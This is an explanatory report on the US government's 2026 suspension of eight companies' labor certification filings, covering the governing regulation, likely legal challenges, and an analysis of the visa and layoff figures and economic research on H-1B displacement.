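The Justice Department runs the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, which it started in Trump's first term and relaunched in 2025. The first settlement after the relaunch was with Epik Solutions, a California technology recruiter that had preferred H-1B holders. It paid $71,916, according to the Justice Department. Another case concerned Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions, a Virginia company that posted AI-generated advertisements. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Obtains Settlement with a Company that Used AI-Generated Advertisements* says that some of the text limited consideration to applicants with H-1B and certain other temporary visas. That kind of exclusion is visible in the advertisement itself, but in the certification cases the advertisement looks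 open to everyone, so investigators have to examine what happens to people who answer it.

The Instacart settlement was the fifteenth since the relaunch. The department says the initiative has obtained more than $34 million in back pay and $16 million in penalties, including amounts from the first term.

**Project Firewall** is the Labor Department's enforcement drive against H-1B violations. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, then the labor secretary, launched it in September 2025 and was to approve the investigations herself. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Threatens H-1B Ban for Rule-Breaking Businesses* (2025) reported that employers faced fines and exclusion from the program, and that lawyers expected inspectors to visit workplaces and audit wage records. Until then, most investigations had started with tips from workers, and officials had conducted them by mail or other remote means.

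The department's website listed only five employers banned from the H-1B program in the previous two years. Charles Kuck, an immigration lawyer, asked why there were so few if abuse was so widespread. The low number is evidence against widespread abuse only if the department was actively looking for violations. An agency that relies mostly on workers' complaints would probably miss many, because workers whose right to stay may depend on their employer may be reluctant to complain.

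Officials also use the name Project Firewall more loosely. The Instacart settlement, which concerned green card recruitment, fell under both Project Firewall and the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, according to KQED's *Instacart to Pay $5 Million Over Alleged Hiring Discrimination Against US-Born Employees* (2026). The EEOC counts the settlement as one of four public settlements over "anti-American" bias since 2025, and Budd reports five related lawsuits are pending.

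**The $100,000 fee** applies to new H-1B petitions and has no direct connection with labor certification. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 19 September 2025. Most petitions had previously cost less than $3,600, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. United States*. Federal judges have reached different conclusions about it:

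- In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld the fee, because she found that immigration law gives the President broad power to restrict entry. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had brought the case, appealed.
- In June 2026, Judge Sorokin in Massachusetts held that the fee was an unconstitutional tax and that the agencies had also introduced it improperly.
- On 30 September 2026, Judge Gilliam in California blocked the agencies from enforcing it until they have gone through public notice and comment. His order covers both the original proclamation and the one-year extension that Trump had signed on 18 September.

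The fee is therefore not in effect, according to the Justice Action Center, which represents plaintiffs in the California case. Judge Gilliam left the proclamation in place and did not decide whether the fee is a tax. The administration could address his procedural objection by taking public comments on a new fee, such as the $103,265 replacement it proposed in August, but that would not resolve Judge Sorokin's constitutional objection.

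In July 2026, Inspector General D'Esposito's office announced a tougher effort against fraud in the H-1B and certification programs. It asked for reports from US workers who believed such fraud had displaced or harmed them, and from foreign workers who had experienced coercion, fraudulent recruitment or "benching", which means leaving a worker without assignments and often without pay. The office was looking for employers and labor brokers who file fraudulent applications and force workers to hand back part of their wages, and it mentioned forced labor and human trafficking, Upstox reported. These accusations are much more serious than failing to list a job on a careers page. Neither the request for reports nor the later posts tied Cognizant to any of these particular schemes.

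### What has the government published about the eight firms?

Before the Labor Department suspended Cloudera, the Justice Department had filed a complaint with dates, job titles, salaries and the text of the error message. Cloudera could respond to each point, and outsiders could judge the evidence for themselves. The public record on the eight firms is much thinner:

- **Microsoft.** Officials have not identified a job, an advertisement or a certification application that they believe was fraudulent. The denial by its president, Brad Smith, concerns the claim that foreigners replaced laid-off workers and not the conduct of its labor market tests, about which the government has given him nothing specific to answer.
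- **Adobe.** Officials have said that it is under investigation but have not described what they think it did.
- **Cognizant.** The record consists of D'Esposito's posts in September and the company's inclusion in the October announcement.

- **Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Wipro, HCL Technologies and Capgemini.** Officials have published no separate allegation against any of the five.

Apart from Microsoft, none of the eight gave Reuters a substantive reply when it first reported the suspensions.

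In its note, Morrison Foerster reports the grounds for the whole group as categories of wrongdoing, such as fraud and willful misrepresentation, and does not say which firm the department suspects of which.

Investigators often withhold evidence while they are still collecting it, so the lack of a complaint does not mean that the evidence is weak. Without one, the public argument relies mostly on the earlier cases, which are more relevant to some of the eight firms than to others. Facebook, Apple, OpenAI, Cloudera and Instacart mostly hire for their own products and services, as Microsoft and Adobe do, and investigators could compare their certification process with their ordinary careers websites. None of the five is an IT services firm like Infosys or Wipro. Investigators should be able to make the same comparison at those two firms, but the government has not published one.

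In mid-November, D'Esposito said he expected more suspensions in both the certification and H-1B programs. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration warns of more H-1B, PERM suspensions for universities, companies* (2026) reported that universities as well as companies could be affected.

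## What legal power lets the department stop a company's applications?

A Labor Department regulation, 20 CFR 656.31, lets the department stop processing an employer's applications when it learns of possible fraud in the certification program. The suspension can initially last up to 180 days, and the employer gets no hearing or appeal. The regulation covers most of what officials announced on 8 October 2026, but it less clearly covers the refusal to accept new applications and the open-ended terms that Vice President Vance described.

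### How a suspension works

The immigration statute makes certification the Secretary of Labor's job but does not mention suspending employers. The department gave itself that power by regulation, and its rules have allowed suspensions for "possible fraud" since 1977. Much of the current wording comes from a rule the department issued in May 2007, partly to stop people from buying and selling certifications.

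Under 656.31(b), as shown on eCFR in August 2026, a suspension can begin in two ways. The department may learn that an employer, or its lawyer or agent, is involved in possible fraud or willful misrepresentation in the program. It must then refer the matter to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security or another suitable government body, and send the Inspector General a copy. Or the department may learn that one of those bodies is already investigating.

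The word "possible" means the department can suspend a company's applications before deciding whether a misrepresentation was willful. In 2007 the department explained that a willful misrepresentation is one that a person makes intentionally and knowingly, so an employer that honestly misread the recruitment rules has not committed one. One commenter on the 2007 rule asked for a defense for people who mistakenly believed the rules allowed their conduct, but the department did not add one.

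Once it has grounds, the department may suspend "any" application involving the employer, including those it has no reason to doubt. If it suspects a lawyer, it can also suspend any application from that lawyer's clients. Sonderling probably took his phrase "involving these companies" from this provision, where "involving" covers the different roles of employers, lawyers and agents. If so, he was not hinting at a wider ban. The regulation also requires every employer to have a federal employer identification number, which suggests that a subsidiary with its own number, as LinkedIn may have, counts as a separate employer.

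The department must notify the employer of a suspension in writing, unless the investigating agency asks it in writing not to. The letter does not have to give reasons. The department argued in 2007 that a warning can damage an investigation. The government named these eight firms at a news conference, so that concern hardly applies and each should have received a letter.

The initial limit was 90 days until 2007, when the department doubled it and gave itself the power to extend suspensions. Virtually every commenter opposed the plan, but the department said the program's "extensive history of fraud" outweighed their concerns. By the end of the 180 days, the National Certifying Officer, who runs the department's Office of Foreign Labor Certification, may resume processing some or all of the applications or extend the suspension until any investigation or court case is over. An extension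 requires no new evidence and has no maximum length. If prosecutors bring criminal charges connected with the program, a separate paragraph of the regulation allows a suspension until the case ends.

After an acquittal, the department must decide each pending application on its merits. A finding of fraud also ends the suspension, but the certifying officer may then deny applications that contain false statements. The department has to debar a guilty employer to keep it out of the program after the suspension ends.

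### Debarment and the milder tools

Debarment excludes an employer from labor certification for up to three years. The department must first determine that the employer committed one of six kinds of violation, which include selling certifications, willfully giving false information and repeatedly failing to comply with audits. It then sends a notice that explains in detail what the employer did, when the penalty starts, how long it lasts and how to appeal. The department generally must send this notice within six years of the date of the application in question.

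The employer has 30 days to ask for a review by the Board of Alien Labor Certification Appeals, a panel of Labor Department judges. A request made within that time puts the debarment on hold until the board decides, and the board may hold a hearing and consider the evidence afresh. An employer can therefore stay in the program while it appeals a finding against it, but one that is only under suspicion loses access immediately.

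A suspension could also last longer than the maximum penalty for proven violations. The Justice Department reached a settlement with Cloudera about 21 months after first notifying the company, but what appears to be the Apple investigation took about four years, which is longer than that maximum.

The regulation gives the department four other ways to deal with a doubtful application or employer. All six tools compare as follows:

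| Tool | Trigger | Proof required | Maximum length | Appeal to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Review of an application, or random selection | None | 30 days to respond, plus one extension of up to 30 days | None against the audit itself |
| Supervised recruitment | Missing or inadequate documents, a material misrepresentation, or another reason the officer finds appropriate | The officer's judgment | Two years for future applications | None listed |
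| Denial | The application breaks the rules, a suitable US worker is available, or the hire would harm US workers' pay or conditions | The officer's finding on that application | No fixed term, but the employer can usually apply again | Yes, within 30 days |
| Revocation | A certification already granted was "not justified" | The officer's finding, after 30 days for rebuttal | Permanent for that certification | Yes, if the employer filed a rebuttal |
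| Suspension | Possible fraud, or an investigation into it | Possible fraud or willful misrepresentation | 180 days, then until investigations and court cases end | None listed |
| Debarment | One of six kinds of violation | A determination that the violation occurred | Three years | Yes, and the appeal delays the penalty |

Supervised recruitment comes closest to solving the problem the government alleges. The certifying officer approves the advertisement, chooses where it appears and receives the applications before passing them to the employer. That would make it hard for an employer to hide a vacancy or lose résumés. But it would take a lot of staff, particularly for a filer as large as Microsoft.

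An audit is less work for the government. The officer asks for the evidence behind an application, and if the employer does not answer on time, the department denies the application and the employer cannot appeal. Audits can show which advertisements an employer ran and why it rejected each applicant, but they are less useful for finding people who never managed to apply.

A suspension covers only applications, so the department would have to use revocation to cancel certifications that the eight firms already hold. The officer must send the employer a detailed statement of the grounds, consider its rebuttal and reply within 30 days. The immigration service or a US consulate can also invalidate a certification after a determination of fraud or willful misrepresentation. Officials do not appear to have announced either step against any of the eight.

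Knowingly giving false information in an application is also a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but only prosecutors can bring charges.

### Does the October action fit the regulation?

The department can suspend a company only over possible fraud or willful misrepresentation in the certification program itself. An investigation into whether a firm underpaid its H-1B workers would not be enough. A discrimination case would count only if the same facts suggested that the employer had misled the department.

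Cloudera's case met that condition. The U.S. Department of Labor pointed to the company's statement that no qualified Americans were available. That statement would be a misrepresentation if Cloudera knew its application process did not work.

The only public grounds for the October suspensions are the broad ones that Morrison Foerster reported. Of these, fraud and willful misrepresentation are grounds under 656.31, but misuse of immigration programs is a wider category that could include conduct unrelated to labor certification. The department probably had enough to suspend each firm if at least one investigation of that firm concerns its certification applications. The investigator could be the Inspector General, since the regulation allows for an "other government entity", although a company might argue that this means a body outside the Labor Department.

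The companies have the better reading of the regulation on whether the department can refuse to accept new applications. The regulation lets the department suspend "processing", and it defines an application as one "submitted by an employer". This suggests that an employer may still file an application, which the department then holds without deciding it. Another paragraph of the regulation refers to a "suspension of processing of pending applications". When the department suspended Cloudera, the department's news release mentioned only the processing of applications filed by or for the company.

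The government could reply that accepting an application is the first step in processing it, and that 656.31(b) covers "any" application, while the paragraph on acquittals covers only "pending" ones. That reading is possible, but it would let the department impose the main effect of debarment without establishing a violation. The dispute matters to workers because their priority dates depend on the department accepting the application.

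The regulation does not allow a suspension to be indefinite from the start. Vance said the suspensions would last as long as necessary, but that may not describe the actual orders. If the letters to the companies set a term of 180 days, as Cloudera's suspension did, they comply with the regulation on duration. Counted from 8 October 2026, that term would end on 6 April 2027. The National Certifying Officer could then lawfully extend the suspensions for as long as the investigations continue, which would be close to what Vance described.

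The regulation does not specify what happens if the officer makes no decision by that date. A company would argue that its suspension had lapsed because the initial period ended without an extension. The government could cite the general wording that allows a suspension until an investigation is complete, but that reading would make the 180-day limit almost meaningless.

Cognizant's 180 days may end earlier, on 7 March 2027, because the Inspector General announced the company's suspension on 8 September. The department might instead treat the October announcement as a new suspension with its own 180 days. Cognizant could object that this delays the decision the regulation calls for, particularly if both suspensions rest on the same suspicions.

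Vance linked the end of Microsoft's suspension to its treatment of American workers, and The Korea Times quotes him as telling the company, "you've got to hire great American workers". The regulation contains no such condition, and a company can comply fully or commit fraud regardless of how many foreign workers it employs.

However, the regulation doesn't list criteria for resuming applications early, so the government has some discretion over what to require. It could reasonably ask Microsoft to advertise the jobs in its certification applications the way it advertises other vacancies, because this would reduce the risk of a sham labor market test. A general demand for more American employees would be harder to connect to fraud. That demand could also cause a separate legal problem if "American" meant only citizens, since the law against citizenship discrimination also protects refugees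 and many green card holders.

The regulation lets "the Department" suspend processing of a company's applications and lets the National Certifying Officer decide whether to resume processing or extend the suspension. Under the regulation, the Inspector General only receives a copy of the referral. Congress has also barred agencies from assigning inspectors general to run the programs they are supposed to investigate independently.

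In September, however, ThePrint reported that Inspector General D'Esposito announced he had suspended Cognizant's filings himself. Mathrubhumi's *Trump administration suspends Cognizant's US green card filings over alleged fraud* quotes him as saying "Cognizant's PERM filings are suspended", which leaves open who gave the order. If D'Esposito gave it, Cognizant would have a strong argument that the September suspension was invalid. That argument fails if the certification office gave the order and he only publicized it, which may well be what happened.

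The October action has no such weakness, because the labor secretary announced it. Sonderling had been acting secretary since April and took office as secretary on 2 October after Senate confirmation (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The eight firms can't argue that an acting official lacked the power to suspend them. The government could also rely on the October action to fix any defect in Cognizant's earlier suspension, but the 180 days would then more naturally run from October.

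### Could a company challenge the suspension in court?

As of early December 2026, none of the eight firms appears to have sued over the October suspensions, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Law firms have published notes for employers, including one by Mayer Brown on Legal 500. Morrison Foerster described recent enforcement as "an unambiguous signal" that the administration is putting the protection of US workers first.

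A company would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The act lets courts set aside agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's legal authority or ignores required procedures. Courts can also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but a claim of unreasonable delay would be weak at this stage. Ordinary applications were taking about a year in autumn 2026, so a few extra months would not look extreme.

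The government would first argue that the case is premature. Courts normally review only final agency action, and a suspension does not decide whether an application will succeed. The companies could answer that refusing new applications has final effects, because workers cannot later recover the priority dates they lose. Extending the suspension in April would weaken the government's argument.

#### Excess of authority

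A company could challenge the power itself, because Congress never expressly granted it. Commenters made this argument about debarment in 2007, pointing out that Congress had written debarment into the H-1B and H-2A (farm worker) programs but not into permanent labor certification.

The department replied that an agency has inherent authority to protect the integrity of its programs. It relied on *Janik Paving & Construction v. Brock*, a 1987 federal appeals court decision that held the department could debar a government contractor for overtime violations, although the statute listed other penalties and did not mention debarment. It also cited a 1990 law that lets anyone submit evidence about an employer's application or the employer's failure to meet the terms of a certification. The department argued that Congress would have had little reason to require it to receive such evidence if it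 could not act on it.

Courts might examine this reasoning more skeptically now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The government would still have a good case for the basic power, because pausing applications is milder than debarment, the statute sets no deadline for deciding them, and the department has had some form of this power for almost fifty years.

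The company would be more likely to succeed with a narrower claim that accepts the regulation but argues that the department broke it by refusing new applications. Agencies have to follow their own regulations until they change them. The government might ask the court to defer to the department's reading of "processing", but courts generally do so only when a regulation is truly ambiguous and the reading is the agency's considered position. A sentence at a news conference would be weak evidence of a considered position.

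The department's own defense of the 2007 rule would help the companies. The department said then that the longer suspension period was a matter of "agency practice and procedure" and therefore exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public, though it had taken comments anyway. If a suspension is only a procedural pause in handling applications, it is difficult to justify using one to exclude a company from the program or change whom it hires.

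#### Arbitrary action

An agency has to give a genuine and rational reason for what it does. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it gave appeared contrived. Vance's remarks would be the companies' best evidence that the department wanted to change their hiring and used fraud as a justification. But courts are reluctant to infer from politicians' public statements that an agency's stated reason is false, and an agency may have a political motive as well as a lawful reason. If the department's files contain solid evidence of possible fraud at Microsoft, Vance's comments probably won't matter much.

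The companies could also ask why the department did not choose supervised recruitment, and why it selected these eight employers. The government would answer that investigators have to start with some employers and that the regulation does not require them to try a milder tool first. It might add that judges cannot review the decision to suspend because it is discretionary. That argument would be weak, because 656.31 sets conditions that a court can check: a particular kind of suspicion, a connection with the certification program and an initial limit of 180 days.

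If a firm sued, the government would normally have to give the court the record on which it based its decision. The government could ask to keep sensitive parts secret while the investigations continue, but a judge could still see whether it had separate grounds for each firm. A company confident in its recruitment practices might welcome that review more than one whose emails could embarrass it.

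#### Lack of process

The regulation requires only written notice, so a company that received a letter could not argue that the department broke its own rules by skipping a hearing. It would have to argue that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires more than notice, which is difficult because courts often hold that applicants have no protected right to a benefit they have not yet received.

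Cases about government contractors offer the companies some help. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the government could suspend a contractor briefly while it investigated. But it held that fairness required notice of the charges and some opportunity to answer them if the suspension was long. The department relied on a contracting case, *Janik*, to justify its power, so it could not easily dismiss the comparison. However, the contractor in *Horne Brothers* risked losing government business that it might need to survive. Microsoft and the other firms can keep operating and employing people on H-1B visas, so a court might require fewer procedural protections for them.

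#### What a company could win

If a company sued and won, a judge could order the department to accept new applications, explain its decision or lift the suspension, but officers would still have to decide whether to certify each application. The department could also issue a new suspension with better reasons if its evidence supported one.

This makes negotiation more attractive, especially for a company that hopes to return quickly and has other business with the government. If talks fail, 6 April 2027 would be a natural time to sue, because by then the department will have had to resume processing, extend the suspensions or let the initial period expire without a decision.

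## Did foreign hires replace American workers?

At the October news conference, Vice President Vance said Microsoft had laid off 6,000 American workers in the previous year while it "benefited from 6,300 H-1B visas and almost 3,000 green cards" (ABC News, *Vance suspends Microsoft from a green card program*, 2026). He concluded that the company had replaced each of those workers with "one and a half foreign indentured servants".

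The figures do not support that ratio, because most of the visa approvals were for people who already worked at Microsoft. The company could still have replaced particular Americans with foreign workers, but nobody has published the personnel records that would show whether it did. Economists who have studied H-1B hiring more broadly disagree about whether it reduces Americans' employment or pay.

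### The sum behind "one and a half"

Vance appears to have added the visas to the green cards and divided by the layoffs:

(6,300 + 3,000) / 6,000 = 1.55

This would measure replacement only if the 6,000 were all the Americans Microsoft laid off that year, every visa and green card went to a newly hired foreigner, and nobody received both.

Vance's layoff figure of 6,000 seems to come from a single round of cuts. Microsoft announced about 6,000 job losses in May 2025 and about 9,000 more in July, according to Tech Times UK's *Did Microsoft Replace Laid-Off Staff With Foreign Workers?* (2026). The American Bazaar puts the total for 2025 at nearly 16,000. These cuts were worldwide, and Microsoft does not appear to have said how many were in the United States. Its filings in Washington state, where it is based, cover 3,202 workers for the year. The US total was therefore at least 3,202 and probably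 well under 16,000. It could be close to 6,000, even if Vance took that number from a worldwide count.

Some of the US staff who lost their jobs were foreign workers. When Vance made a similar complaint in July 2025, Microsoft told CFO Dive that employees on H-1B visas "also lost their roles".

A higher layoff figure would lower Vance's ratio of foreign workers to layoffs. With 15,000 layoffs instead of 6,000, his visa and green card numbers give a ratio of 0.62. The ratio is a poor measure of how a company treats American workers, because a company could lower it by laying off more of them.

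### How many of the visas were for new hires?

The 6,300 visas are H-1B approvals by USCIS, the immigration service, which recorded 6,258 for Microsoft in fiscal year 2025. An employer needs a new approval to hire someone on an H-1B visa, to extend an employee's stay and, in many cases, to move the employee to a different work location. One person can therefore account for several approvals, even in the same year.

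USCIS sorts H-1B approvals into "initial" and "continuing" employment. The National Foundation for American Policy, in *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025), counted 1,394 initial approvals for Microsoft and 4,863 continuing ones. The foundation campaigns for a higher limit on H-1B visas, but these figures come from the government.

Microsoft said about 80% of the roughly 6,000 H-1B applications it submitted in the last fiscal year were to extend or change the status of existing employees (IANS, *Microsoft defends H-1B hiring amid US action*, 2026). The other 1,200 or so were for new employees, all of whom were already living legally in the United States. Microsoft said these new employees equaled 1% of its US workforce. Its president, Brad Smith, said someone had "failed to inform the vice president accurately about our numbers" (Bishop, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith pushes back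 on Vice President JD Vance’s visa fraud*, 2026).

The comparison with the whole workforce makes the number look small. A more useful figure would be the share of Microsoft's US hires that year who were on H-1B visas, which the company did not include in its statement. It also matters little to an American job seeker that the successful candidate already lived in the country. Many of these hires were probably graduates of US universities or employees of other technology companies, and an American could have wanted the same job.

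CNBC's analysis of the federal data found that about two-thirds of Microsoft's approvals in fiscal year 2025 went to people who already worked there, according to Tilo (2026), in *Two-thirds of Microsoft's H-1B approvals went to existing staff*. That would leave nearly 2,100 approvals for people new to the company, more than Microsoft's figure of 1,200.

Tilo notes that Microsoft counted applications and CNBC counted approvals. This can explain only a little of the gap, because USCIS rejected just 0.4% of Microsoft's initial petitions that year. Three other differences probably matter more:

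- **Workers who changed employers.** USCIS counts an H-1B worker who moves to Microsoft from another company under continuing employment, although the worker is new to Microsoft. Continuing approvals made up 78% of Microsoft's total. If CNBC took out the people who had changed employers, about 690 of them would be enough to bring that share down to two-thirds.
- **Former students.** Foreign graduates of US universities can work for a time on their student visas. When Microsoft moves one of its own employees from a student visa to an H-1B, USCIS counts an initial approval, but Microsoft can accurately call it a change of status for an existing employee.
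- **Different years.** USCIS assigns approvals to the federal fiscal year in which it decides them, as it explains in *Understanding Our H-1B Employer Data Hub* (2019), so CNBC's figures run from October 2024 to September 2025. Microsoft's own fiscal year ends in June. When it referred in October 2026 to "the last fiscal year", it could have meant a period that began nine months or a year later than CNBC's.

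Both counts can therefore be right, and both show that most of the approvals Vance treated as replacements were for people who already worked at Microsoft.

### Counting the same person twice

The "almost 3,000 green cards" are probably labor certifications, because the Labor Department counts those by employer. Many would be for H-1B workers Microsoft already employed. If one of those workers also had a visa extended that year, Vance's total counts that person as two replacements, even though Microsoft made no new hire.

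The result depends heavily on the figures chosen. The last column uses the 15,000 job cuts that Microsoft announced worldwide in May and July 2025.

| What is counted | Number | Per layoff, with 6,000 layoffs | Per layoff, with 15,000 layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B approvals plus green cards (Vance) | 9,300 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| All H-1B approvals | 6,258 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Approvals for people new to Microsoft (CNBC's share) | about 2,090 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
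| Initial approvals (National Foundation for American Policy) | 1,394 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Applications for new employees (Microsoft) | about 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

None of these ratios measures replacement. If Microsoft dismissed a salesperson in Ohio and hired an AI researcher in Redmond, the researcher did not take the salesperson's job. But 1,200 hires could include many replacements if the company put new H-1B workers into the same teams and roles it had just cut. Finding out would require matching the eliminated jobs to the new hires' jobs by duties, place and date.

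Critics of Microsoft can also object to which workers it kept, regardless of whom it hired. In a year of heavy layoffs, the company renewed thousands of H-1B workers' permission to stay, which let them keep their jobs while some Americans lost theirs. But the law does not generally require an employer to dismiss H-1B workers before Americans.

### The totals since 2009

Labor Secretary Sonderling said that since 2009 the eight firms had "requested almost 3 million foreign workers", received more than 230,000 H-1B approvals and obtained more than 100,000 labor certifications. Blake quotes him as calling the result "hundreds of thousands of jobs that were taken from American workers".

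The 3 million figure probably refers to positions listed on labor condition applications, the first filing for an H-1B worker. Employers can list several positions on one form, do not have to fill them, and need a new form for most extensions. In *Microsoft applied to fill thousands of foreign worker positions*, the Washington Examiner reported that Microsoft filed 4,776 of these applications between September and March of fiscal year 2025, covering 14,181 positions. In that full year, it received only 6,258 H-1B approvals, most of them for existing staff. A total based on these forms can therefore be many times the number of people hired, and Sonderling's total is 13 times his own figure for H-1B approvals.

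Sonderling's figure of 230,000 approvals is a better guide than Vance's to the number of new H-1B workers, because it most likely counts only initial approvals. It averages about 13,500 a year for the eight firms together, which is too few to include extensions, since Microsoft and Tata Consultancy Services alone received about 12,400 approvals of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. A count of initial approvals does, however, leave out workers who joined from other US employers.

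Adding the 100,000 certifications to that figure would again count many people twice, since a worker might have received an H-1B visa in 2012 and a certification in 2015. The total also wouldn't show how many of the foreign workers' jobs would otherwise have gone to Americans. Some would have, but a firm might also have left a position empty, moved it to India or never won the contract that created it.

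The totals also reflect the past more than the present, at least for the IT services firms. The seven largest Indian-based companies received 4,573 initial approvals in fiscal year 2025, 70% fewer than ten years earlier, according to the National Foundation for American Policy. Initial approvals for Cognizant, an American company, fell from 2,873 to 743 in a single year. Microsoft's rose over the same year, from 1,264 to 1,394.

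Published rankings of H-1B employers differ for similar reasons. CNBC ranked Microsoft third in fiscal year 2025, while Ortutay ranks it fifth, which matches the fiscal year 2026 order. CNBC put Amazon's 2025 total at 19,178, but Brookings' *How the Trump administration is eroding the immigrant talent pipeline* put it at "over 13,000," perhaps because Amazon petitions through several subsidiaries.

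### What an employer must do after layoffs

The labor certification rules allow a company to sponsor foreign workers after a layoff, but require it to offer its former employees a chance at the job first. Under 20 CFR 656.17(k), this duty applies if the employer laid off anyone in the same area and in the same or a related occupation in the six months before filing the application. The employer must notify every potentially qualified US worker it laid off, consider those who are interested and document the results. An occupation is related if most of its essential duties are the same.

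Suppose Microsoft lays off software engineers in Redmond at the start of July. If it applies in November to certify a software engineer's job there, it must first contact the laid-off US workers who might be qualified. If one is qualified and wants the job, the application fails. If Microsoft waits until late January, it no longer has to contact them, though they can still answer the job advertisements. Layoffs of accountants in Redmond or engineers in Atlanta would not trigger this requirement for that job.

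The rule covers only involuntary departures, so employees who accept the buyout Microsoft offered in October 2026 would not normally count. It also covers only the employer's own layoffs. If a bank lays off its technology staff and gives the work to an IT services firm, that firm does not have to contact the bank's former employees when it applies for a certification.

The rule probably already applied to some Microsoft jobs when the suspension began, because the company had announced 4,800 job cuts worldwide in July 2026. Investigators could check whether Microsoft notified the right people, but officials have not publicly accused it of failing to do so.

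Other large companies stopped applying after their own layoffs. Google paused new certification applications in January 2023, soon after it announced 12,000 job cuts. Amazon also paused that year and later extended its pause through 2024. The law did not require either company to stop altogether, but they may have expected too many qualified Americans, including their own former staff, to respond to the advertisements. This suggests that the labor market test can restrain employers when many engineers are looking for work. It does not establish that Microsoft acted improperly by continuing, because the test's result depends on which jobs a company cuts and which it wants to certify.

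H-1B law is weaker on this point. Most employers can hire an H-1B worker soon after they lay off an American in the same occupation. Stricter rules apply to "H-1B-dependent" employers, which among larger companies are those with at least 15% of their US staff on H-1B visas. These employers must promise not to displace similar US workers in the 90 days before and after they file a petition, and must ask their clients about displacement too. But the rules exempt any H-1B worker who has a master's degree in the field or earns at least $60,000, an amount Congress set in 1998. The median starting pay for H-1B workers is now $103,000, according to PBS News' *Trump says skilled foreign workers take jobs away from Americans*, so the exemption covers most of them.

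Companies could replace Americans directly without breaking the law. In 2015, Disney laid off about 250 technology workers in Florida and gave their work to contractors that included HCL and Cognizant. Some of the employees had to train their replacements. Around the same time, the utility Southern California Edison similarly replaced workers using Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services. A federal judge dismissed lawsuits by former Disney workers in 2016, and the Labor Department found no violation in the Edison case. All four contractors are among the firms suspended in October 2026. These cases are better evidence of replacement than the figures for Microsoft, but they are more than ten years old and concern H-1B visas rather than green cards.

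### Research on displacement

Zeke Hernandez, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, says such cases are real but not typical. In Marketplace's *Is the H-1B visa program taking jobs from American-born workers?* (2026), he said the evidence "shows the opposite" of the government's claim, with jobs and wages for US-born graduates going up in areas where employers hire H-1B workers. Some good studies support him, but at least one important study suggests otherwise.

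It is hard to tell whether foreign hires replace American workers, mainly because companies hire more foreign workers when business is good and usually hire more Americans too. A simple comparison would make H-1B workers look beneficial even if they displaced some Americans. Economists have partly solved this problem by using the H-1B lottery. When employers request more visas than the annual limit allows, USCIS chooses among the requests at random, so later differences between winning and losing companies should mostly result from the visas.

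Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen used the H-1B visa lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022). In those years, USCIS accepted petitions in the order they arrived and held a lottery only among those that came in on the day the visa limit was reached. The researchers linked the lottery results to tax and patent records and found that firms employed about 1.5 fewer other workers for each new H-1B worker they gained. They also found little or no effect on patents, and some evidence that average pay fell and profits rose.

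Their estimate happens to match Vance's ratio, but it measures something different, because it compares what firms did with and without an extra visa. It is most informative about small firms, since one more worker barely changes the payroll of a company like Microsoft. The workers who lost out may also not have been American, because a firm that failed to get a visa for one foreign graduate might have hired another who already had permission to work.

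Parag Mahajan and four colleagues reached a more favorable result in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (2024). They studied the April 2007 lottery, the first large one, which USCIS held after employers exceeded the annual limit almost immediately. They used Census Bureau records that link employers to their workers to distinguish US-born employees from immigrants. Firms that won more visas hired more college-educated immigrants, grew larger and were more likely to survive. The researchers found no overall loss of jobs for US-born graduates at these firms, but outcomes differed among groups of existing employees.

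The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Doran and his colleagues counted all other workers, while Mahajan's team looked separately at US-born graduates, so both findings could hold if extra H-1B workers mainly displaced other immigrants. The studies also covered different firms. The earlier lotteries included only employers that happened to file on the last possible day, while the later one included a much larger group that had rushed to apply as soon as they could. A visa can also save American employees' jobs if it keeps a small company in business.

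Mahajan's study is probably the better guide to whether an employer's US-born graduates lose out, because it could identify them and covered more firms. But it cannot rule out that some Americans lost jobs while others gained them. Neither study tested a company of Microsoft's size on its own, or separated IT services from other industries well enough to settle the argument about Infosys or Wipro.

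Studies of single firms also miss effects on the rest of the economy. Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber looked at 219 US cities between 1990 and 2010 in *STEM Workers, H-1B Visas, and Productivity in US Cities* (2015). When foreign workers in science and technology increased by one percentage point of a city's total employment, wages for US-born graduates rose by about 7 to 8%. Hernandez has this kind of evidence in mind. The finding depends on the cities where foreign workers had settled earlier not being likely to prosper anyway, which the researchers could not fully test.

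In *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the US* (2017), John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales used a model of the technology boom from 1994 to 2001 to estimate what would have happened with less immigration. Wages for US computer scientists would have been 2.6 to 5.1% higher in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8% more Americans would have worked in the field. The rest of the country would have been slightly worse off, because foreign computer scientists made technology better and cheaper.

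The National Foundation for American Policy argues that there is no fixed number of jobs for foreign workers to take. It points out that the number of US-born workers in computer and mathematical occupations grew by 141% between 2003 and 2024. Total employment grew faster, by 166%, so the foreign-born share must have increased. The figures rule out the idea that every foreign programmer takes a job from an American, but they don't show whether American employment would have grown even more without foreign workers. A 2020 study by Madeline Zavodny for the foundation found lower unemployment and faster earnings growth among graduates where H-1B workers were more common. It has the same limitation, because employers in a growing occupation tend to want both Americans and foreigners.

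### Do the jobs move abroad?

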